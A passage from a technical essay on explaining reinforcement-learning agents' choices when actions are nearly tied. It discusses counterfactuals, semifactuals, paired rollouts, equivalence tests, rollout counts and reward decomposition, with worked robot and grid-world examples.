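$$\tfrac12\log_{10}\frac{7.15}{6.85}\approx 0.009$$

A different choice of *R* would move all six probabilities up or down together. But the figures should be treated with caution, because the opening state is probably one of the least urgent in the game, with no bullet yet about to hit the ship. They are also averages over nine agents, so if some agents strongly preferred moving left and others right, the result would look like a tie even though no single agent was indifferent. The same could have happened with the 20 robots in room 0, but there the calculation shows independently that the two doors are equal. Nobody can do such a calculation for Space Invaders, so the hypothesis needs a test on individual agents in many different states.

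For car racing, the published results can't settle the question. *Analysis of Explainable Goal-Driven Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous Simulated Environment* reports only the average chance of finishing the track over all 12 actions, which was 75% by the learning-based method and 62% by introspection. An average of 75% could mean that every action has a 75% chance, or that ten actions have a 90% chance and the other two always end in a crash. Only in the second case could a driver's question about turning right have a good answer.

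### Counterfactual states near a tie

A user who gets nothing from an action contrast might ask instead what would have had to be different for the agent to choose the other action. Near a tie, the trouble is that almost anything will do. Write *g*(*s*) for the gap between the chosen action *a* and the alternative *a′* in state *s*. An agent that always takes the highest-valued action switches from *a* to *a′* where *g* falls to zero. For a small change δ to the state,

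$$g(s+\delta)\approx g(s)+\nabla g(s)\cdot\delta$$

where the gradient $\nabla g$ shows how quickly the gap responds to each feature. The nearest state in which the agent switches is therefore at a distance of roughly

$$\frac{g(s)}{\lVert\nabla g(s)\rVert}$$

Suppose a delivery robot chooses between two corridors. The gap changes by 0.1 for every metre the robot moves sideways and by 0.0005 for every percentage point of battery charge. The table shows how far each feature alone would have to change to flip the decision.

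| Action gap | Change in position | Change in battery charge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 metres | 1,000 percentage points (impossible) |
| 0.002 | 2 centimetres | 4 percentage points |

When the gap is large, the battery can't explain the decision, because no possible charge would change it. When the gap is small, the robot can truthfully report that it would have taken the other corridor if its battery had been at 76% instead of 80%. This explanation is valid, changes one feature slightly, and describes a state the robot will soon be in. It does well on all the usual criteria, and would probably convince the user that the robot chooses its routes based on its battery charge. The floor colour or the time of day could provide an equally good explanation by these criteria, if the network's values respond to them at all.

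The approximation fails when two actions tie over a whole region, because *g* and its gradient are both zero there. The agent's tie-breaking rule then determines where it switches actions. On the empty grid, an agent that goes right whenever right and down tie will first go down in the right-hand column. If someone asks why it didn't go down from the starting corner, the nearest counterfactual state is nine squares away. That distance results from a line of code that picks the first action on a list, though it can look like a firm preference.

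Many suitable counterfactuals may exist for a single decision. Gajcin and Dusparic call this the *Rashomon effect*, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Criteria such as proximity and sparsity are meant to pick the most useful counterfactual, which works when the candidates differ clearly in quality. Near a tie, dozens may have almost the same score, and the one the user sees will depend on how the developer scaled the features.

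The effect also occurs between policies. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 networks, differing only in their random starting points, to imitate the same expert in a simulated taxi that had to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. A model checker, a program that computes every state a policy can reach and its probability, found that 82 networks behaved identically and always completed the jobs. Gross and colleagues then ranked the ten features of the state by how strongly they influenced each network. The rankings differed, so they conclude that the behaviour does not determine a single explanation.

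The disagreement was fairly mild. In the 21 printed rankings, the top four features are always whether the task is over, the remaining fuel and the taxi's two coordinates. Only their order varies, along with the order of the less important features. But counterfactual explanations also concern situations that didn't arise, where networks that behave identically in five-job runs may behave differently. Gross and colleagues gave five of the networks more jobs than they had trained for. With seven jobs, the networks' chances of finishing were 0%, 100%, 0%, 18% and 94%. An explanation based on a counterfactual state from outside the usual runs may therefore be true of one network but not of another that has behaved identically so far.

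### Too many repairs, too few failures

Whole runs have a related problem, which depends on whether the run failed. Suppose the grid has a pit four squares right and four squares down from the start, and the agent falls into it after four moves right and four down. Changing any one of those eight moves would have taken the agent past the pit, and it could still have reached the goal, so eight repairs tie for the fewest changes. Of the 48,620 shortest routes to the goal, 30,980 avoid the pit.

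*Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis et al., 2021) limits the number of changes, but this doesn't help to choose between the eight repairs. With a limit of one change, all eight reach the goal in the same number of moves, so they rank equally. Preferring recent changes would select the eighth move. That gives the user a definite answer, but the eighth move was no more responsible for the fall than the first.

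When a run succeeds, the user may ask what would have made it fail. On the grid without a pit, nothing would if the agent can keep moving until it arrives. Even a time limit may allow several mistakes, because each wrong move adds at most two moves to the route, one to make it and one to undo it. If the limit is 30 moves and the shortest route takes 18, the agent can make six wrong moves and still arrive in time. The nearest failure then differs from the actual run in at least seven decisions, so it would be misleading to call any one of them the reason for the success.

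Successful runs are not always this robust. With the pit in place, changing one move can make the agent fall in on 23,520 of the 30,980 safe routes. Robustness depends on whether the agent can recover from a mistake, so searching for nearby failures is worth trying wherever there are dead ends.

### What brings the contrast back

The result of 100% against 100% was calculated for reliable moves, no deadline, and only actions that avoid dead ends. Dropping any of these conditions can restore the contrast, and allowing dead ends does so most strongly, as the exits in rooms 1 to 4 show.

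A deadline turns a delay into a failure. If the six-room robot has only three moves, staying in room 0 has a success probability of 0%, and "I didn't wait because I would have run out of time" is a complete explanation. Both doors still have a success probability of 100%. A limited battery or fuel tank has the same effect. Gross and colleagues' taxi can complete a trip with a detour if its tank is full, but the same detour on its last few units of fuel would end the run before the passenger arrives.

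The agent's Q-values may not reflect the deadline. In one of the small tasks designed by van Seijen and colleagues, an agent has 12 steps to collect a small reward and a large one. When trained with a low discount factor, it takes the small reward first and gets both, but with a high discount factor it goes for the large one first and runs out of time before it reaches the small one. The high-discount agent's Q-values are learned as if there were no time limit, so they are higher for the wrong order. An explanation of such an agent should compare the two orders by simulating them with the 12-step limit in force.

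Risk restores the contrast only if it differs between the options. In the version of the six-room task with 10% random moves, a robot that otherwise plays perfectly has about a 90% chance of success from either room 1 or room 2. Whatever the robot does in room 0, it eventually ends up in one of those two rooms. Taking the left door, taking the right door and staying put therefore remain tied, each with about a 90% chance of success.

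If the doors on the left-hand route are less reliable, so that 20% of moves there go astray, the chance of success from room 1 falls to 79%, while from room 2 it is still 90%. The robot then has a good reason to go right. Van Seijen and colleagues include a similar task, in which wind pushes the agent to the left 40% of the time, whatever it does. The agent must choose between a short route beside a harmful object and a longer one that keeps away from it. Either choice can be explained as a trade-off between speed and safety.

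A single state can contain both a clear contrast and a near-tie. Schroeter and colleagues trained a simulated drone to find mailboxes in a 40-by-40-metre square. The drone knows how far away the mailbox is but not in which direction, and it receives a large penalty for trying to leave the square. When the drone is near the bottom right corner, the mailbox is usually to the left or ahead. When the task was to find a single mailbox, the success probability was 97% for moving left and 88% for moving right. When the drone had to keep finding new ones, it was 97% for moving forward and 95% for moving left. The exact percentages are not very reliable, because the method rescales the Q-values within each state before converting them to probabilities. But the pattern makes sense, since moving right takes the drone towards the edge, while forward and left are equally good guesses about where the mailbox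 might be.

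## Telling a real difference from an artefact

Near a tie, a system may also report a difference that isn't there. The clearest case is the six-room task, where the two routes are mirror images, so any gap between the doors of room 0 must come from the robots or the measurement. After 50 attempts, the right door was ahead by 22 percentage points in the version without random moves, and the left door by 18 points in the version with them. A system could use either gap to give a fluent answer to "Why that door?", but the two answers would contradict each other. Cruz and colleagues warn that an explanation from early in training may sound coherent even when it is wrong, which could lead people to trust the robot when they shouldn't.

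Chance differences in which route a robot explores first can grow into a large gap with practice. If a robot happens to reach the table through the right door, that door's Q-value rises, so the robot goes right more often and gets more practice in rooms 2 and 4. This makes the right-hand route even more successful. The published figures are averages over 20 robots, so the gaps for individual robots were probably much larger. If those gaps had a standard deviation of 60 percentage points, for example, the average would still have a standard deviation of about 13 points, and gaps of 22 and 18 points in opposite directions would not be very surprising.

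Part of such a gap may reflect a real difference in the robots' current abilities, since a robot that has practised only one route will fail more often on the other. The rest arises because the memory-based counts still include mistakes that the robots have already learned to avoid. To separate the two, one would have to stop the training and send each robot through each door many times.

### The exploring spaceship

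Counts from training also include moves that the agent made only to explore. *Explaining Agent's Decision-making in a Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Scenario* (Muñoz, Portugal and colleagues, 2022) applies the memory-based method to a spaceship in a 10-by-10 grid, whose squares are numbered row by row from 0 at the top left to 99 at the bottom right. The ship has to escape from a corner surrounded by black holes, collect a shield from square 93 and fly into a wormhole at square 7. Muñoz and colleagues trained it on these three subtasks separately, with 10,000 to 20,000 attempts at each.

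In one of the paper's example explanations, the ship is in square 16 and has just moved up. The reason given for not going left is that left had a 30% chance of reaching the wormhole and up had 80%. But going up leaves the ship one move from the wormhole, and going left leaves it three moves away, with the nearest black hole still two squares off. Unless it had already used almost all of its 100 moves, a ship that steers properly would reach the wormhole after either move, and going left would only take two moves longer.

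The missing successes probably come from exploration. The ship learned with an *ε-greedy* rule, which sometimes picks an action at random and otherwise takes the one with the highest Q-value. By convention, ε is the share of random choices. Muñoz and colleagues set ε to 0.7 but don't say whether this is the random share or the greedy share, so the ship may have moved at random either 70% or 30% of the time.

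The first subtask is small enough to work out which reading fits. The ship starts in a pocket of seven squares, and the only safe way out is down from square 21. From square 11, just above square 21, the published chances of escape are 60% for going down and 25% for going left. The table compares these with the chances for a ship that knows the best route, reaches square 11 after two of its ten moves, and is equally likely to go in any of the four directions when it moves at random. A move off the grid leaves the ship where it is.

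| | Down from square 11 | Left from square 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimate | 60% | 25% |
| 70% random moves | 53% | 22% |
| 30% random moves | 83% | 71% |
| No random moves | 100% | 100% |

The published numbers are close to those for 70% random moves, so ε probably has its usual meaning. We can learn little from them about the policy the ship learned. A ship that follows its learned policy has no reason to go down and then turn left or right into a black hole, though Muñoz and colleagues give that possibility as the reason going down falls short of 100%. If the ship goes left from square 11, it can come straight back and still escape in six moves in total.

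For the whole mission, they average the success probabilities of the three subtasks, which introduces another error. A ship with an independent 60% chance of completing each subtask would complete all three about 22% of the time, but the average is 60%.

It is easy to avoid counting exploratory moves by switching exploration off after training, resetting the counters and counting only new attempts. If the agent will still explore when people use it, exploration should stay on at the level it will have in use, because the random moves are then part of its behaviour.

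### A gap that depends on the scale

To make negative Q-values fit the introspection-based formula, Schroeter and colleagues rescaled the drone's Q-values in each state *s* as follows:

$$Q_{\text{norm}}(s,a)=\frac{\bigl(Q(s,a)-Q_{\min}\bigr)(R^{M}-b)}{Q_{\max}-Q_{\min}}$$

where $Q_{\min}$ and $Q_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest Q-values observed in that state, $R^M$ is the maximum reward and *b* is a small constant. (As printed, the formula gives the lowest value 0, which still has no logarithm. Presumably *b* should be added at the end.)

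This keeps the order of the actions but discards the size of the gaps between them. For example, four actions might have Q-values of 50.0, 49.9, 49.8 and 49.7, which most people would call a tie. The table shows their success probabilities when these four values alone set the range, and when the range also includes an early estimate of 0.

| Q-value | Range 49.7 to 50 | Range 0 to 50 |
|---|---|---|
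| 50.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 49.9 | 91% | 100% |
| 49.8 | 76% | 99.9% |
| 49.7 | 0% | 99.9% |

The same tie can therefore look like a choice between certain success and certain failure, or like no choice at all. Q-values of 50, 40, 30 and 20 would give the same percentages as the middle column, and so would −50.0, −50.1, −50.2 and −50.3, which might belong to an agent that fails whatever it does. Schroeter and colleagues acknowledge that if the agent hasn't learned the task, its highest Q-values might still produce large success probabilities.

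For the drone near the bottom right corner, the figures are 97% for moving left and 88% for moving right. Undoing the logarithm puts these at roughly 87% and 58% of the way up the observed range, so the nine-point difference is about 30% of that range. Without knowing the range, we can't tell whether that is a large or trivial amount of reward. The same is true of the near-tie of 97% and 95% in the continuing version of the task.

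The 88% also isn't the chance of finding the mailbox. The drone has 150 moves, and a move to the right uses up about two of them. Trying to leave the square doesn't end the attempt. If a drone can find the mailbox at all, one move to the right would hardly change its chance of success.

The direction of the preference is more trustworthy, because Schroeter and colleagues also checked it in the opposite corner. They expected the pattern to reverse there, and it did, with 95% for moving right and 86% for moving forward. Mirroring a state like this is an easy check wherever the environment is symmetric. If the agent's preference reverses along with the scene, the agent is probably responding to something real. In room 0, the mirrored scene is the same room, so a preference between the doors cannot reverse and will always fail this check.

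### Errors larger than the gap

Even without any conversion, Q-values are estimates, and when two actions are nearly tied, the errors may exceed the gap between their values. Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions*, cite an agent for the game Seaquest whose Q-values averaged 15, while the gap between its best and second-best actions averaged 0.04. In their own experiments with DQN, a standard method for training a network to estimate Q-values, the network overestimated its future reward in all 57 Atari games. An overestimate that is the same for every action doesn't change the gap, but in the Seaquest example, errors that differ by more than 0.04 could reverse the order of the two actions.

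Errors also make gaps look larger than they are. Suppose two actions differ by 0.04 in true value, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The agent then picks the better action only 52% of the time. The estimated gap averages about 0.56, fourteen times the true one, because the agent always subtracts the smaller estimate from the larger. Even an exact tie would produce a gap of about this size. In a real network, the errors for different actions are partly shared, which weakens the effect.

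Confusing two nearly equal actions has almost no effect on the agent's performance. According to *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015), performance suffers only when the gap between the actions' values and the noise are of similar size and neither is small. Explanations are least reliable when the gap is tiny. The agent's choice is still fine, so developers who look only at scores will not notice that the stated reason for it is mostly noise.

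An agent's preferred action can change very quickly during training. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) compared the actions that Atari agents preferred before and after a single update of the network. In a typical run, the preferred action changed in about 10% of states, and it still changed in about 5% late in training, when scores had stopped improving. They had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10% of states, and the median guess was 1,000.

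Not every change in the preferred action is evidence of a tie. Schaul and colleagues found that most changes were not between actions with the same effect, and that noisy updates to deep networks were the most likely cause. Small gaps between action values do contribute, since a training method that widens them reduced the number of changes. One can test a particular explanation by loading the last ten or so saved versions of the agent and running the same counterfactual query on each. If the preferred action keeps changing, the explanation describes only one saved version.

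*Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) presents training rules that deliberately widen the gap between actions' Q-values while preserving the best policy. These rules make the agent's choices more reliable, but the gap no longer measures how much reward the agent would lose by taking the other action. Two agents could behave identically in the same building and have very different gaps because their developers used different training rules.

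### Trying both actions

Rollouts avoid most of these problems, because they measure what happens after each action instead of relying on the agent's estimate. The procedure needs a simulator that can start from the state in question:

1. Freeze the policy, with exploration set as it will be in use.
2. Decide how large a difference in success probability would matter to the user.
3. Start two rollouts from the same state, one with the chosen action and one with the alternative, and let the frozen policy make every later decision.
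4. Use the same chance events in both, and record whether each rollout succeeds and how long it takes.
5. Repeat with new chance events, then compare the difference in success with the threshold from step 2.
6. Train the agent again from different random starting points and repeat the test.

Researchers have to set the threshold before running the rollouts, or they will be tempted to pick one that makes the result look interesting. The right threshold depends on how serious a failure would be. A difference of five percentage points may be negligible for a robot that fetches a cup and can try again, but not for one that carries a patient.

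The duration of the alternative action also matters. The formulas in *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* imply that the differences in value between actions shrink in proportion to the time between decisions. If a controller decides a hundred times a second, changing one action will have almost no effect, however bad that action would be if it continued. If a driver asks why the car didn't brake, the car should brake for a second or two in the alternative rollout.

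If neither the environment nor the policy involves chance, one rollout per action is enough. The success probability is then either 0 or 1, and running more rollouts would repeat the same result. In other cases, using the same chance events for both actions can save a lot of work. Suppose 1,000 pairs of rollouts give these results:

| | Alternative succeeds | Alternative fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Chosen action succeeds** | 920 | 30 |
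| **Chosen action fails** | 10 | 40 |

The chosen action succeeds 95% of the time and the alternative 93%. In 960 of the pairs, both actions have the same outcome, so these pairs don't favour either. The evidence comes from the other 40. With *n* pairs, of which *b* favour the chosen action and *c* the alternative, the difference and its standard error are

$$\hat d=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \text{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

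Here the difference is 2 percentage points with a standard error of 0.63, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 3.2 points. If the two sets of rollouts had used independent random numbers, the same success rates would have given an interval from −0.1 to 4.1 points, which includes zero. Sharing random numbers narrows the interval more when the paired outcomes agree more often. Some simulators draw all their random numbers from a single sequence, so once the actions differ, paired rollouts can use the same number for different events. It is safer to give each source of randomness its own sequence.

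A model checker can compute exact success probabilities without simulation. Gross and colleagues did this for their taxi, in an environment whose full model had 72,064 states. For larger problems, *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes a compromise called deep statistical model checking, which simulates many runs of the trained network choosing actions in a formal model and estimates a property with a bound on the error. Both approaches need someone to write the model first.

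### Three possible verdicts

A common mistake is to run a test for a difference, find none, and announce a tie. A test with too few rollouts will miss real differences, so its silence proves nothing. To establish a tie, one needs an *equivalence test*, which tries to rule out every difference large enough to matter. The usual version computes a 90% confidence interval and accepts a tie if the whole interval is smaller than the threshold in both directions. With a threshold of 5 points, possible results include:

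| 90% interval for the difference | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 70 to 90 points | A real difference |
| −2 to 3 points | A tie |
| 1 to 3 points | One action is slightly better, but for the user it is a tie |
| −4 to 9 points | Undecided |

The 1,000 pairs above belong in the third row, with an interval of 1.0 to 3.0 points. An explanation like "I chose this action because it has a 95% chance and the other has 93%" would be statistically sound but would still give the user a poor reason.

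A system should be able to answer "undecided". If it must always choose between "different" and "equal", it will report one of them as fact even when it has too few rollouts to tell. Comparing only success probabilities can also miss a difference in something else, such as the step that the robot loses by waiting in room 0. When success probabilities are tied, the system should therefore compare times, energy use or whatever else the user cares about.

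### How many rollouts

The number of rollouts needed grows quickly as the difference gets smaller. The table gives approximate numbers for unpaired rollouts at the usual 5% significance (a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none) and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference).

| Success probabilities | What the test should establish | Rollouts per action |
|---|---|---|
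| 90% and 9% | A difference | 7 |
| 95% and 93% | A difference | 2,200 |
| 90% and 90% | A gap below 5 points | 620 |
| 90% and 90% | A gap below 2 points | 3,900 |

The first row is room 1 with 10% random moves, where the robot chooses between the onward door and the exit. A handful of rollouts is enough to show that the exit is bad, and the difference is easy to see by watching them. The third row could be the two doors of room 0 in the same version of the task. Confirming that those doors are equally good takes far more work than confirming that the exit is bad.

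For two independent sets of rollouts with success probabilities *p* and *q*, the number needed to detect a difference is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{7.85\,\bigl[p(1-p)+q(1-q)\bigr]}{(p-q)^2}$$

per action. Because the difference appears squared in the denominator, halving it roughly quadruples the work. (For very large differences the approximation is unreliable, and the 7 in the first row comes from an exact test.) Pairing reduces the 2,200 to about 780 pairs if the two outcomes differ in 4% of pairs, as they did in the example.

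In a fast simulator, a few thousand rollouts may take minutes. On a physical robot that needs five minutes per attempt, 2,200 rollouts for each of two actions would take 15 days without a break. Researchers who compare robot policies have the same problem. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) tested one robot policy in two settings and found success rates of 59% and 68% after 100 trials each. They could not establish whether the difference was real with any of the tests they tried, and calculated that doing so would take about 500 trials per setting. A difference between 28% and 80% needed only 7 to 14. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot hands and how to train them, notes that with 20 trials per policy, an 18-point difference still leaves more than a one-in-ten chance that the policy with the lower score is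 actually better.

Even when a difference is this hard to detect, you can't use an ordinary test to check 100 rollouts and then add more if the result isn't yet significant, because every extra check is another chance to be fooled by noise. Snyder and colleagues confirmed in simulations that repeating a standard test after each trial pushes the rate of false findings above the intended 5%. Their own test is *sequential*, meaning that it stays valid when the result is checked after every trial, so it can stop early when the difference is obvious. This suits explanations well, since nobody knows in advance whether a question is about an exit or a tie.

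A finer measure than success or failure can also help. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) extended sequential testing to scores for partial progress and other graded measures. Its tests needed up to 70% fewer trials than standard fixed-size tests, and graded scores distinguished policies faster than success rates did. The explanation must then use the same measure as the test, because an action that gets the robot further through the task on average doesn't necessarily succeed more often.

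### Training the agent again

Even thousands of rollouts of one policy provide evidence about only that policy. After 50 attempts, a robot that has practised the right-hand route might show a large, real gap that passes every test above, while another robot of the same design shows the opposite gap, which also passes.

Robotics researchers often leave out this source of variation because retraining is expensive. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) reports confidence intervals based on 50 real-world rollouts per task, policy and condition, and states that they account for randomness in evaluation but not in training.

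That second kind of chance can have a large effect. Gross and colleagues trained 100 taxi networks on the same data. Most behaved alike, but the other 18 fell into nine further groups. Some of those 18 never completed the five jobs, and others completed them only some of the time.

For a claim about the environment, the sample size is therefore the number of trained agents, not the number of rollouts. If the doors were equally good, each new robot would be as likely to favour one as the other. Five robots would then all favour the same door about 6% of the time, and six robots about 3%, so a unanimous result needs at least six robots to be significant at the 5% level. If the results are mixed, the gap is specific to the individual robot, though it may still be worth reporting to that robot's owner.

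When retraining is impractical, a different policy can make the later decisions. For the robot that acts at random only in rooms 1 and 3, rollouts with its own policy give a 75-point gap in success rate between the doors of room 0. If a route planner takes over after the first move, both doors have a 100% success rate and the gap disappears. In room 1, the exit still has a 0% success rate with the planner, because no planner can bring the robot back onto the floor.

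## What to explain when the actions are equally good

Suppose the rollouts confirm that both doors of room 0 are equally good. The robot went right and reached the table, and a user asks why it didn't go left. Comparing the values of the two doors can't answer this question. But the user may want to know how the robot picked a door, whether the choice made any difference, where the robot was heading, or which of its decisions did matter. The robot can answer all of these questions truthfully.

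### How the robot broke the tie

The simplest answer is "Both doors lead to the table in three moves, and I took the right one because it comes first in my list of actions." The first half is only true if the tie is real. The second half has to match the way the robot picks an action, which varies:

| How the robot picks | What it can truthfully say |
|---|---|
| Highest value, and the first on the list if several are equal | "The right door comes first in my list." |
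| Highest value, and a random draw if several are equal | "I picked one of the two at random." |
| Softmax rule | "I always choose partly at random, and both doors were equally likely." |
| Highest output of a neural network | "My estimate for the right door was slightly higher, but the difference is too small to mean anything." |

The last row covers many modern agents. A network's outputs for two actions are almost never exactly equal, so a robot that takes the action with the highest output will go right every time it starts in room 0. The explanation "I picked at random" would then be false, and a user who watched ten runs would notice.

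Developers can check the stated rule. If the order of the list broke the tie, reversing the list should send the robot through the other door. It also helps to record the action values and any random draw when the robot chooses, because further training will change the values.

From this answer, the user learns whether to expect the same door tomorrow, which matters to someone who works in room 2. The robot can also offer to go left from now on, since that doesn't lower its expected reward. But the doors are equal only in what the designer chose to reward. If the right-hand route passes a ward where patients are sleeping and the reward doesn't include noise, the Q-values will be equal even though the right-hand door is worse for the hospital, and it would be wrong to tell the user that both doors are equally good.

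### Even if it had gone left

A semifactual describes a change that would have left the outcome the same, such as "Even if I had gone left, I would have reached the table." It suits equally good actions because it directly shows the user that the choice between them made no difference.

Gajcin, Jeromela and Dusparic (2024), in *Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the first two algorithms that generate semifactuals for reinforcement learning agents. SGRL-Rewind goes back *k* steps and replaces the actions that the agent took from there. SGRL-Advance starts from the present state and tries different sequences of *k* future actions. Both use NSGA-II, the evolutionary algorithm behind ACTER, and keep only the states in which the outcome is unchanged. They then balance four criteria:

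- *temporal distance* is the number of actions between the original state and the semifactual one;
- *fidelity* is the same measure as in RACCER, and is low when the agent would be likely to take these actions itself;
- *stochastic uncertainty* is the probability that the outcome also stays the same under other random conditions;
- *exceptionality* adds up the probabilities of the transitions along the way, so it is low when something surprising happens.

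The outcome can be any function of the state, such as whether the robot is at the table, but in their experiments Gajcin and colleagues used the agent's next action. That produces statements like "Even if I had been three squares further down, I would still have gone right." On the empty 10-by-10 grid, if the agent goes right whenever right and down tie, such statements would be true of 89 other squares, but none would reveal the tie. The search also doesn't use the alternative action the user asks about, so the user gets the same answer whichever action they choose.

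When actions tie, the outcome should therefore be success. Starting from the table with *k* = 3, SGRL-Rewind could replace the robot's actual moves (right, left, left) with left, right, right. The robot would end up in room 5 either way, so the system should show the user both sequences of moves rather than the state they lead to.

Gajcin and colleagues tested both algorithms on 600 states from the dragon game and 500 from Frozen Lake. They compared the algorithms with S-GEN, a method for one-step predictions, which they set to produce one semifactual per state. They count lower values as better in every row except the first.

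| | Dragon: Advance | Dragon: Rewind | Dragon: S-GEN | Frozen Lake: Advance | Frozen Lake: Rewind | Frozen Lake: S-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States with a semifactual | 87% | 87% | 83% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Temporal distance | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Fidelity | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.97 |
| Stochastic uncertainty | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
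| Exceptionality | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.97 |

The new algorithms' semifactuals are closer to what the agent would do, most clearly in Frozen Lake. The last two rows are harder to interpret. According to the text, a good semifactual involves surprising events and only just preserves the outcome, but the printed objective favours the opposite because it minimises one minus each of these two quantities. When actions are tied, the printed version of stochastic uncertainty is more useful, because an "even if" statement that would have been false half the time explains little.

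As with ACTER on the highway, trying every sequence would be simpler than an evolutionary search. A horizon of three allows at most 216 full-length sequences, while a population of 24 over 25 generations tries about 600. Each sequence would need several runs because of random events.

Chance also affects how confidently the robot can speak. In the 1,000 paired rollouts described earlier, the chosen action succeeded 950 times, and the alternative also succeeded in 920 of those 950. After a successful run, the alternative would therefore have worked too about 97% of the time, so the robot should say that it would "very probably" have worked.

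A semifactual can be false even when the building is symmetric. A robot that acts at random in rooms 1 and 3 would have had only a 25% chance of reaching the table through the left door. The explanation should instead be that the left-hand route is just as short but the robot hasn't learned to use it.

A true semifactual can still mislead. Gajcin and colleagues cite a psychological finding by McCloy and Byrne that semifactuals make an outcome seem more inevitable. A user who hears that the first door made no difference may conclude that the robot can't go wrong, even though the next room has an exit it must avoid. It is safer to add when the robot's choices do matter: "Even if I had gone left, I would have reached the table, but after that I had to avoid the exits."

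### Trade-offs behind equal totals

Two actions can have the same value for different reasons. Suppose a delivery robot has learned separate Q-values for speed and safety, and takes the left-hand route:

| | Speed | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Right | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Difference | +20 | −20 | 0 |

An action contrast based on the totals would show no difference between left and right. With the components, the robot can say, "Left is faster and right is safer, and with my current priorities they are equally good." This is probably the most useful thing it could say, because the user can then state a preference. If safety counted for 1% more, right would be worth 80.5 and left 80.3.

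With a dozen components, the full list of differences is too long for a sentence. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, shorten it to a *minimal sufficient explanation*. Let $\Delta_c$ be the difference between the chosen action and the alternative on component *c*. The total disadvantage of the chosen action is

$$d=\sum_{c:\,\Delta_c<0}|\Delta_c|$$

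and the explanation contains the smallest set *M* of advantages that outweighs it:

$$\sum_{c\in M}\Delta_c>d$$

It also includes the smallest set of disadvantages needed to show that every advantage in *M* is necessary. This set contains the fewest disadvantages whose total exceeds the sum of all the advantages in *M* except the smallest.

For example, suppose the chosen route scores +20 on speed, +15 on battery use, +5 on noise, −25 on safety and −3 on wear. The disadvantages add up to 28. Speed and battery use together outweigh them with 35, so the robot can leave out noise. It can also leave out wear, because the safety disadvantage alone is larger than the speed advantage and so shows why battery use is needed. The robot can say, "This route is less safe, but it is faster and uses less battery."

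Now suppose safety is −35. The disadvantages add up to 38 and the advantages to 40, so only all three advantages together outweigh the disadvantages. Both disadvantages are needed to show that all three advantages are necessary, so the minimal explanation lists all five components. If safety is −37, the advantages and disadvantages both add up to 40, so no set of advantages outweighs the disadvantages and there is no minimal explanation.

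This happens at every exact tie, because the advantages then sum to *d* and no selection of them can exceed it. Near a tie, the set can leave out only advantages that sum to less than the action gap, so the explanation gets longer as the gap shrinks.

Replacing ">" with "≥" wouldn't help. In the two-component example, speed alone would then count as a sufficient reason to go left, and safety as a sufficient reason to go right. The set of disadvantages would be empty in both cases, so the explanation would omit the other side of the trade-off. (Juozapaitis and colleagues also state that both sets are empty if the chosen action is better on every component, but this contradicts their definition, because an empty set adds up to 0, which isn't greater than *d* = 0.) A system should therefore check for a tie first and, if it finds one, report the largest differences in both directions.

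The components also have to describe the policy the agent actually follows. An older method, HRA, trains each component as if all later actions served that component alone. In a grid world with treasure and gold, Juozapaitis and colleagues found an HRA agent standing directly below the treasure and walking into a wall until time ran out. Its Q-values for delaying included reward for both the gold and the treasure, but it never collected both. Their method, drQ, updates every component using the same next action, the one with the highest total Q-value.

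drQ's components provably converge to the correct values in problems small enough for their values to fit in a table. But if two actions tie, there may be no single set of correct values. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the delivery robot is one move away from the junction between its two routes. Its total value is 72 whichever way it turns at the junction, but its speed component is 45 if it goes left and 27 if it goes right. If it tosses a coin, the speed component is the average, 36, which matches neither route.

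Reward decomposition does not help with the doors of room 0, because mirror-image routes have equal components as well as equal totals. It also fails if the components mean nothing to the user. In the game Lunar Lander, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that the agent's decisions depended almost entirely on rewards the designers had added to guide learning, such as rewards for velocity and distance to the landing pad. Near the ground, the penalty for crashing had little effect. This information would be useful to a developer but would not reassure a passenger.

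If a simulator is available, this kind of explanation doesn't require retraining the agent, because one can run rollouts and add up the discounted rewards of each type separately.

### Where the robot is heading

The delivery robot's speed component depended on a turn the robot hadn't taken yet. In *Hierarchical goals contextualize local reward decomposition explanations*, Rietz, Magg and colleagues (2022) argue that single-step explanations generally have this weakness. When several policies are optimal, the user can't tell which one the numbers describe.

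They demonstrate it with a simulated robot in an arena 12 metres square. At each step, the robot moves 25 centimetres north, south, east or west. It has to visit two targets, one on the left and one on the right, in either order, while keeping away from an obstacle that mostly affects the way to the left. Its reward has two components. The navigation component is −10 per step, minus the distance to each target it hasn't visited. The obstacle component is a penalty that grows as the robot gets closer to the obstacle.

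Rietz and colleagues trained an agent with drQ until it succeeded every time, then placed it exactly halfway between the targets. It slightly preferred going east, and its obstacle values were very low. An observer might conclude that the agent is heading for the right-hand target, where the obstacle doesn't matter. But it could also take one step east, then turn round and drive past the obstacle, in which case someone may need to intervene.

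Editing the state so that the robot had already visited the right-hand target made the obstacle values noticeably larger, although neither the robot nor the obstacle had moved. Even then, the numbers didn't show why the robot preferred south to north or west.

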